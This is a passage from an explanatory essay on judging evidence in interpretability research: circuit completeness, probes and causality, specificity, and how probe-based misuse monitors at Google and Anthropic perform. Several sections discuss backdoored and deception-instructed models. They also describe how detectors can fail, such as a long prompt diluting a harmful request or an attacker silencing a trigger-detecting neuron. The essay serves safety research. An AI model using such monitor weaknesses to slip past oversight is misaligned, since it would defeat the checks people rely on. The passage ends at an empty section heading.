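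The theory assumes that a gate connects directly to the output. When gates are nested, both kinds of one-at-a-time test can miss components that matter. Suppose the right answer appears if P and Q are both on, or if R and S are both on. Switching off P in the clean run changes nothing, because R and S still work. Switching on P in the corrupted run changes nothing either, because Q is still off. The same is true of Q, R and S, so all four components look irrelevant in both tests. There are also other kinds of gate, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Both searches would detect an XOR gate's inputs, so the sorting rule would mislabel it as an ADDER.

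### Coverage measures

Barez and colleagues use "completeness" to mean how much of a behavior the identified components account for, which is easier to measure. None of the three measures they suggest requires testing subsets.

Loss recovery applies when a researcher replaces a model's activations with reconstructions, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. The loss *L* measures how badly the model then predicts text:

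*loss recovery = (L reconstructed − L ablated) / (L original − L ablated)*

Suppose the loss is 2 in the original model, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 when the researcher sets the activations to zero. Loss recovery is 7.6/8, or 0.95. If the researcher instead replaces the activations with their average, and the loss rises only to 4, the same reconstruction scores 1.6/2, or 0.8. A baseline with a higher loss makes any reconstruction look more complete. The loss is also an average over a lot of text, so a reconstruction can score high even if it has lost a behavior that occurs once in a million tokens.

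Unexplained variance compares the reconstruction *ĥ* with the actual activation *h*, whose average is *h̄*:

*unexplained variance = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²*

This measure depends on how large and how common a signal is, which may have little to do with its importance. Suppose the total variance is 100, and a feature has the value 10 on one prompt in 10,000 and 0 on all the others. A reconstruction that omits this feature adds only about 0.01 to the error, or 0.01% of the variance. Even if the feature were the trigger for a backdoor, its omission would be too small to show in a rounded score.

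Behavioral coverage is the share of prompts on which ablating the identified components has at least a minimum effect. It doesn't show whether other components matter too. In the A and B example, ablating A lowers the output by 3. If every prompt behaved this way and the minimum effect were 2, A would have 100% coverage even though the explanation omits B. The first MLP would probably have high coverage too.

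Even by measures of this kind, explanations are usually partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioral variance.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether a circuit that passes every test is the only one that does. They used exhaustive search, which is possible only in tiny networks. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

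The circuit-first approach involved listing every possible subnetwork and running each one by itself, which turned up 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. The next step was to find ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

In the algorithm-first approach, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could be carrying it out. XOR has several equivalent formulas. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers tested two such algorithms and counted a match as perfect if changing an intermediate step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons in the network.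 They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect leveled off after about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

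None of these tests is Wang and colleagues' completeness test. A circuit that leaves out a redundant path can still have perfect accuracy, so testing every *K* might well eliminate some of the 85 circuits. But it could not distinguish between two interpretations of the same circuit, because they include the same neurons and differ only in what those neurons are supposed to compute.

It is debatable how much it matters that different explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but give the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may accept any explanation that works. The problem matters more when a researcher offers an innocent explanation of a behavior as evidence against a worrying one, since both might pass the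 tests.

### Claims that something is absent

One good example can show that a model has a circuit for some behavior X. A developer who says that the model has no such circuit needs a longer argument:

1. The search covered every component that could take part in X.
2. The search covered inputs on which X would operate.
3. If the researchers studied a substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the substitute would show X whenever the original model has it.
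4. The search found no circuit for X.

Only the last premise comes directly from the search, and it is worth little unless the other three are true.

Accounting for every component is harder than it looks. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running in their main experiments, so their circuit is at best a complete account of the attention heads. In a side experiment, they knocked out the MLPs one at a time, and the model still did well except when they removed the first. But when they knocked out the other eleven together, the model could no longer do the name task. The joint test might exaggerate the role of these MLPs, because removing so many at once may have damaged the model in other ways, but the individual tests couldn't rule out a role.

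Examining 99% of a model's components without finding a mechanism doesn't make it 99% certain that the model lacks that mechanism. That would follow only if the mechanism were equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Researchers tend to start with the parts they understand best, and an undiscovered circuit is more likely to be in the other parts.

Coverage of inputs matters because, if X operates only after a rare trigger, ablating its components on ordinary prompts changes nothing. Random sampling can put a limit on how common the trigger is. If a method would always detect X in operation and finds it on none of *n* random prompts, then with 95% confidence X operates on fewer than about 3/*n* of such prompts. For 10,000 prompts, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to about 300 cases in a service that handles a million prompts a day. The limit applies only to prompts like those sampled,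 and an attacker may choose very different ones.

The name circuit shows that an explanation can become incomplete after a small change to the inputs. Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates, in which only the subject's name occurs twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. The S-inhibition heads now also attended to the repeated "Mary". The explanation was useful, because understanding the circuit led Wang and colleagues to this attack, but they say they don't fully understand what happens in the new sentences.

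When researchers search a simplified copy of the model because the original is too hard to read, the copy's fidelity matters. A sparse autoencoder's features leave out whatever it fails to reconstruct, the difference *h − ĥ*. If X depends on that remainder, no search of the features will find it. A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. In feature absorption, a known failure, a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some inputs, so a researcher who watches only the broad feature would think the concept was absent.

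Some substitutes leave out whole types of computation. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a 2025 tool that replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, which are networks that imitate the MLPs using sparse features. It then graphs how the features influence one another on a single prompt. The tool holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why a head attends to one word and not another. This missing step is decisive in the name circuit, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A researcher looking for this mechanism in such a graph could easily conclude that it didn't exist.

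Researchers can estimate how often a search for circuits misses one by running it on a model whose circuits they already know. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing on small networks with handwritten weights, and they cite a circuit-finding tool whose developers checked it on a simple model that ran a known algorithm. If a search found the known circuits, a negative result on another model would be more convincing, at least for similar circuits.

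### Three explanations of one small network

In some very small networks, researchers can directly examine every component and every input, but even there, careful explanations have turned out to be incomplete. The best example is a network that learns to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. A standard choice is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row always gives one of the same 120, and the network has to predict which. The network has a single hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs.

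Chughtai, Chan and Nanda gave the first explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Mathematicians can represent each group element as a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. According to this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer and converts the product back into a group element. The paper offered four lines of evidence, including ablations.

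Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and disagreed. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that it multiplies matrices. Instead, they found that nearly every neuron sorts the rearrangements into a few classes, called cosets, and responds the same way to all members of a class. For example, one neuron might help rule out every answer that moves the first object to the fifth place. Combining enough of these clues identifies a single rearrangement.

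Stander and colleagues gathered unusually thorough evidence. Across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, the equivalent group for six objects, more than 99% of the neurons showed the coset pattern to some degree. In 126 of the S₅ networks, deleting the neurons without the pattern had no effect on accuracy. The researchers also predicted the results of several interventions, including that reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons would ruin the calculation and that reversing both would do no harm. Accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. They concluded that they had "completely" reverse engineered the network.

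A year later, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both explanations had gaps. The matrix explanation treated the hidden layer's calculation as a black box. The coset explanation gave a condition for when a neuron's two inputs should cancel out, but many different sets of weights meet that condition, and some of them would give wrong answers. It also left out the network's bias terms.

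Wu and colleagues' own explanation combines the two. The networks contain the matrices, which produce the coset pattern by shuffling a small set of vectors among themselves. This also explains why networks in the first paper learned one family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. The common family shuffles five vectors and needs at least 25 neurons, whereas the rare one shuffles ten and needs at least 100.

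Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into proofs about accuracy. They used each explanation to build an idealized network and calculated the margin by which the right answer outscored the others. They also calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this distance, the real network must also be right. Even if the explanation is false, the guaranteed accuracy can't exceed the real accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof faster than trying every input.

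Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The coset explanation gave a proven lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half of the networks its bound was also 0%, and inspection showed that many of these did not fit the explanation. The researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

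A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the proof has to assume the worst case for everything an explanation leaves unspecified, and all 100 networks did show the coset pattern. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and got results in the same direction. Passing those causal tests had therefore been weak evidence for the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues, including Chughtai, mention the dispute when they warn that interpretability researchers too often treat hypotheses as conclusions.

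Theorists have since studied how training produces these networks. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer networks with tiny initial weights learn the task one irreducible representation (a family of matrices that doesn't split into smaller ones) at a time. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyzes networks that see every possible input during training. Researchers can use such results to decide what to look for, but they still have to check each trained network's weights to see whether it matches the theory.

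## Correlation and specificity

Necessity, sufficiency and completeness all describe what components contribute to one target behavior, so they don't provide evidence of two other properties that matter for safety, correlation and specificity. The operator of a monitor needs to know how reliably a signal occurs together with the misuse it should flag (correlation), whether or not the signal helps cause that misuse. Someone who edits a fact needs to know that the edit changes little else (specificity).

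### Reading a concept the model does not use

The usual evidence of correlation is decodability. A concept is decodable from a model's activations if a probe trained on those activations can predict it on new examples. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations and a cutoff.

A probe can accurately predict a concept from a model's activations even if the model never uses the concept. The activations may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may have picked up something correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech. Or it may have memorized each word's label, using the activations only to identify the word.

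Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe is memorizing. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one in every sentence, so "cat" might always be number 17. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

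| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe could memorize most of the random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

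*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that seemed the least selective when measured with control tasks, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing about the random labels. Each label depends only on the word, and the activations reveal the word, so a high control score may not be due entirely to the probe.

A good control task also has to preserve the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Patching in earlier activations worked more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in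 their main analysis still beat the control.

Beating a control task shows that the activations contain the concept, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by erasing information from the activations of BERT, a Google model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for some property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

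| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction, intact | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |

Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance. For example, a probe could easily read where phrases start, but erasing this information did no harm, while erasing part of speech did a lot of harm. Joshi and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that part of speech hardly mattered, but the table shows the opposite.

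The results apply to one place in the model and one task. Elazar and colleagues erased the information just before BERT's final prediction, and suggest that earlier layers may already have processed the phrase boundaries. In that task, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did.

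An erasure that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. The model may have another copy of the information, the probes may have missed a nonlinear form of it, or the intervention may have failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tested its steering method at a place where it was expected to change the model's answer. The method changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the information. A low probe score doesn't prove that information is absent, either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that a representation can affect behavior even if the probes tried can't decode it.

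The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses also appears with concepts that matter for safety. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The model was told to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. The researchers broke the probe's direction into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

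Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers. Ablating 16 features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. In a stricter test, the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, and the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12% and probe-only features 8.5%. The probe's own features therefore had some effect, but its weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a sharper difference between what probes could read and what affected the output in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read the task's variables from the network's internal states, but deleting the probes' directions had about as little effect as deleting random ones.

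### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues take their three-level causal ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is refusal, where *y* is whether the model refuses and *h* is its activation at some layer.

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
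| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

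An associational claim is that *p(y | h)* differs from *p(y)*, so knowing the activation helps predict refusal. This could be true even if the layer does nothing to cause refusal. For example, an earlier layer might detect that a request is harmful, pass this information to the layer under study, and trigger the refusal by another route. A probe on the layer under study would then predict refusal well.

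An intervention can rule out the possibility that the layer only receives a copy of the harmfulness signal and doesn't affect refusal. The researcher sets the layer's activation to a chosen value *h̃* and compares the resulting refusal probability, *p(y | do(h := h̃))*, with the ordinary refusal rate. If the layer only received a copy, the rate would stay the same.

A counterfactual claim is about one particular run of the model. As with necessity, researchers disagree about whether rerunning the model with a patch is enough to establish it. Even if it is, a claim this high on the ladder can apply to very few inputs, so a counterfactual about one jailbreak may be useless for the next.

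A higher level of evidence isn't always more useful. A company that wants to know how often its alarm will miss an attack is asking about association, and it couldn't work out the miss rate from even a perfect causal account of one attack.

### Logical and causal conditions

"Necessary" and "sufficient" have logical meanings that are easy to confuse with their causal ones. In logic, a signal is necessary for a behavior if it is present whenever the behavior occurs, so an alarm based on it never misses a case. A signal is sufficient if the behavior occurs whenever the signal is present, so an alarm based on it never goes off falsely. Neither condition requires the signal to cause anything. Causal necessity and sufficiency concern what happens when a researcher removes or restores a component.

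Here is an invented example where the two meanings come apart. A model with a backdoor writes insecure code on 100 of 1,000 test prompts. A researcher looks at three components:

- N is a neuron that responds to the backdoor's trigger, but no later layer reads it.
- G is an attention head that the model needs for writing any code at all.
- A inserts the vulnerability when the trigger is in English. Another component does so when it is in French.

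| Component | Prompts on which it is active | Insecure replies missed by an alarm on it | False alarms | Insecure replies left after ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| G | 600 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

N is logically necessary and sufficient for insecure code, so it makes a perfect alarm, but ablating it has no effect. G is causally necessary, but an alarm based on it would be wrong five times out of six. A causes insecure code, but an alarm based only on A would miss every French trigger.

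The table doesn't show that N's perfect record holds only while the trigger activates N. The backdoor doesn't depend on N, so an attacker or further training could silence N and leave the backdoor working.

This distinction helps explain why Barez and colleagues defend the probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored models. The probe used the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, without having seen any examples of the trigger. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter only has to detect the danger, not explain it.

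But the same survey lists "evaluating alignment or safety" as an inappropriate use of probing, and early detection as an appropriate one. These judgments seem consistent only if one separates the two meanings. A good detection record shows that the signal is close to logically necessary and sufficient on the tested prompts. It doesn't show what the model is doing, or that a model without the signal is safe.

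### Measuring specificity

Barez and colleagues define specificity by comparing an intervention's effect on the target behavior with its effects on other behaviors. Write *s(S, B)* for the average drop in performance on behavior *B* when a researcher ablates the components *S*:

*specificity of S for B = |s(S, B)| / (|s(S, B)| + the sum of |s(S, B′)| over the control behaviors B′)*

Suppose a researcher ablates a component that seems to store which city a landmark is in, and measures the drop in logit difference on that task and three controls:

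| Behavior | Drop |
|---|---|
| Naming a landmark's city (target) | 6 |
| Naming a landmark's country | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 |
| Grammar | 0.5 |

The specificity is 6/8, or 0.75. It would be 1 if the controls were unaffected, and 0.25 if all four behaviors suffered equally.

This score depends heavily on the choice of controls. If the researcher had left out countries, the score would have been 6/7, or 0.86. If the researcher had added translation and found a drop of 4, it would have been 6/12, or 0.5. A high score therefore means little unless the controls include the behaviors most likely to degrade, which are often the ones most similar to the target.

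The formula uses average effects, so it can hide damage within a control, just as a necessity score can hide effects on individual prompts. It also ignores the size of the effects. Drops of 0.06, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 would give the same ratio of 0.75, although such an ablation does almost nothing. Researchers therefore need to report the separate effects as well as the ratio.

Even a large difference between the target and a control can mislead if one task is more fragile than the other. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy by 40 points on a hard reasoning task and by 2 points on simple grammar. The component may be specific to reasoning, or any damage to the model might hurt reasoning more than grammar.

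Neuroscientists deal with the same problem by looking for a double dissociation. In the textbook example, patients with damage to Broca's area struggle to produce speech but understand it fairly well, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area speak fluently but have trouble understanding. If speech production were merely the more fragile ability, the second pattern wouldn't occur. The equivalent in a language model would be one component whose ablation hurts reasoning but not grammar, and another whose ablation does the reverse.

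Tiwari and colleagues' results come close to this pattern. Ablating the features that only the probe relied on shifted the probe's reading by 24% but flipped few answers. Ablating the shared features shifted the reading by 5% but flipped about twice as many answers. One ablation doing more damage overall can't explain the difference.

A double dissociation shows that two behaviors depend at least partly on different components. It doesn't show that either component affects only one behavior, since both ablations might damage a third behavior that nobody measured.

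### Removing the variable from the intervention

Barez and colleagues' score compares different behaviors under the same intervention. To show that a model uses a particular concept, a researcher needs to compare different interventions on the same behavior, one of which leaves the concept out. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a "variable-specific" standard of this kind. The researcher builds a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the concept, and then counts only the excess:

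*specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control*

A perfect match is rarely possible, so the standard also requires the researcher to measure and report the remaining differences.

Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cue made the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. The models seldom mentioned the cue when explaining their answers, but an explanation could depend on it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for three kinds of internal evidence, each with its own control.

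| Apparent evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Innocent alternative | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | They matter for producing any text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
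| A direction in the activations predicts the cue | The explanation doesn't depend on it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

None of the evidence from these three models met the standard. Copying activations from a run with the original cue changed the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale, while copying from a run with a different cue changed them by 0.189. Nearly all the effect therefore came from inserting another run's activations, whichever cue that run contained.

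The result for the direction was less clear-cut. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the direction predicted the cue's contribution to the activations very well (*R²* of 0.95). Erasing it had a small but clear effect, 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself, which was larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with similar geometry. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, and the standard requires less than half. This control applies Hewitt and Liang's random labels to an intervention. Random directions, which Elazar and colleagues used to control for general damage, would not have revealed the problem.

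A fourth model passed one of the tests, in which Eftekharizadeh swapped the cue's direction instead of erasing it. But the real swap changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and about twelve times as much as the random control. The larger edit might explain the larger effect, so the pass is hard to interpret.

Eftekharizadeh treats a failure only as "not established", because the cue might affect the explanation through a route the test didn't cover. That caution seems right, especially since even the largest effect was under 0.3% of the full one. The 50% limit is also a judgment call, and scrambling the labels changed the pattern of comparisons used to learn the direction. The experiments support using scrambled controls more strongly than they support any conclusion about how models explain themselves.

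The two kinds of specificity are independent. An edit might change one fact and nothing else even though the researcher has misunderstood what the edited component represents. Conversely, a direction might really represent deception but also affect how the model writes fiction.

### How finely each task must separate concepts

An intervention is more likely to be specific if the researcher has separated the target concept from related concepts. Joshi and colleagues propose that some tasks need a finer separation than others. Their idea comes from causal representation learning, which studies when a method can recover the variables underlying some data and what ambiguity remains.

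Suppose a model's activations encode two concepts, the sentiment of a text (*s*) and its topic (*t*), and a method extracts coordinates from them.

| Task | Weakest separation that Joshi and colleagues propose | What the method may still mix up |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying inputs in two groups | Affine | Sentiment and topic, as long as the mixture is linear and reversible |
| Steering | Blockwise | Different aspects of sentiment, such as positivity and intensity, but not sentiment and topic |
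| Editing knowledge | Elementwise | Nothing, though each coordinate may have its own scale |

In the affine case, the method might return *u = s + t* and *v = s − t*, where *s* is sentiment and *t* is topic. A linear classifier can still detect sentiment because *s = (u + v)/2*. But someone who mistook *u* for sentiment and raised it by 1, leaving *v* unchanged, would raise both sentiment and topic by 0.5.

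With blockwise separation, sentiment has its own group of coordinates. Changing those coordinates can make a text more positive without changing its topic, but might also make the text more intense. With elementwise separation, positivity, intensity and topic each have their own coordinate, so a researcher can change any of them alone.

The ranking is a plausible conjecture. Joshi and colleagues write that different tasks "may require" different strengths of identification, and they list the weakest separation that is enough for steering or editing as an open question. One part is easy to prove, because if a straight boundary can separate two groups, a straight boundary can still separate them after any reversible linear mixing. Affine separation is therefore enough for a linear classifier, but this doesn't show that every classifier needs it.

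The proposed minimum for steering also seems too strict when labels are available. A researcher with enough labeled texts could find that raising both *u* and *v* by 1 raises sentiment by 1 and leaves topic unchanged. The requirement for editing can be tested with ROME, which changes a layer's weights without first giving each concept its own coordinate. A ROME edit that changed one fact and nothing else would be a counterexample.

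Joshi and colleagues' argument about the data is stronger. If every positive text in a collection is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, the collection alone can't show whether a direction represents sentiment or topic. A probe trained on it could classify sentiment perfectly within the collection and still misclassify positive restaurant reviews.

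## Evidence for runtime monitoring

A monitor for misuse can fail in the same way as the sentiment probe, because users will send it things that its developers never tested. The argument for relying on a monitor has three premises:

1. The signal is usually present when the harmful behavior occurs.
2. The signal is rare otherwise.
3. Both of these hold on the inputs that the monitor meets in use, not just on the test inputs.

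The first two premises are about frequencies, and the third is that those frequencies stay roughly the same. None of them requires the signal to cause the behavior. Neuron N in the backdoor example met the first two perfectly, although ablating it changed nothing. A probe that reads users' prompts is an even clearer example, because it has to detect what the user is asking for, which no component of the model causes.

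A stable correlation is therefore enough. The difficulty is knowing in advance that it will be stable, and causal evidence might help with that.

### From activations to an alarm

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one middle layer's activations at every token, so that attacks would score high and harmless prompts low. The simplest probe they tried scores each token separately and takes the mean:

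*score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n*

Here *xⱼ* is the activation at token *j*, and *w* is the probe's list of learned weights.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request that is a small part of a long prompt. Suppose the request takes up 20 tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the mean is about −0.99, so the probe misses the same request.

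Taking the highest token score instead of the mean fixes this but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens sets off the alarm about 0.1% of the time. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains about nine such tokens, so it almost always sets off the alarm.

A compromise is to average scores over short windows and take the highest average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study does this with ten-token windows, weighting each token by its learned relevance.

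*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe at Anthropic that reads Claude's activations at every layer and updates its score as Claude writes. Training it is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening.

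Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to errors on tokens that the probe scores as harmful. Low-scoring tokens hardly count in an exchange labeled harmful, so the probe can score the opening as harmless, while a high score at any point counts heavily in an exchange labeled harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. More attacks got through when they dropped either change.

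The last step is to choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of prompts. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks at 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic get the largest weight because attacks are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber them even at a low rate.

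### How many alarms are real

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful exchanges it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

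Suppose 1,000,000 exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its alarms (90 of roughly 1,090) are correct.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Recall | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
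| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

Perfect recall would hardly help here, but cutting false positives tenfold would help a lot. A test set with many attacks makes a monitor look too good. In the last row, the monitor is the same as in the first, but nine in ten of its alarms are real.

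A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms. Suppose 1% of harmless exchanges score higher than every harmful one, and the other 99% score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one harmful exchange also flags at least 10,000 of every million harmless ones.

Establishing a low false positive rate also takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts, we can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.1%, by the rule given earlier for rare triggers.

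### Anthropic's probe on real traffic

A system can pass the exchanges that a probe flags to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of refusing them all. Engineers call this a cascade. Anthropic tried it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe scored all the traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. This was a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to recognize requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system then combined the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

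Per million exchanges, the system would give 55,000 a second check and refuse 500. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the example above, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes even if the system caught every attack. That many mistakes may be acceptable for protection against weapons of mass destruction, but the system's alarms could not be trusted without further checking.

The case for the probe is mostly about cost. An all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

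| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a text classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Replacing the small text classifier with a probe coincided with an eightfold drop in compute, but refusals were slightly higher than in the cascade without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which described Anthropic's earlier text-only system. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Their own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement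 came from something other than the probe. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, which confounds the comparison.

Real traffic shows how often a system refuses, but not what it misses unless somebody labels the exchanges it lets through. To measure misses, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of the model. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small text classifier and almost as few as the larger one. But it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

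The probe shared fewer mistakes with the two text classifiers than they shared with each other. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier therefore worked better than combining the two text classifiers, even though it used less compute. The activations seem to carry some information that text classifiers miss.

### What long prompts did to Google's probes

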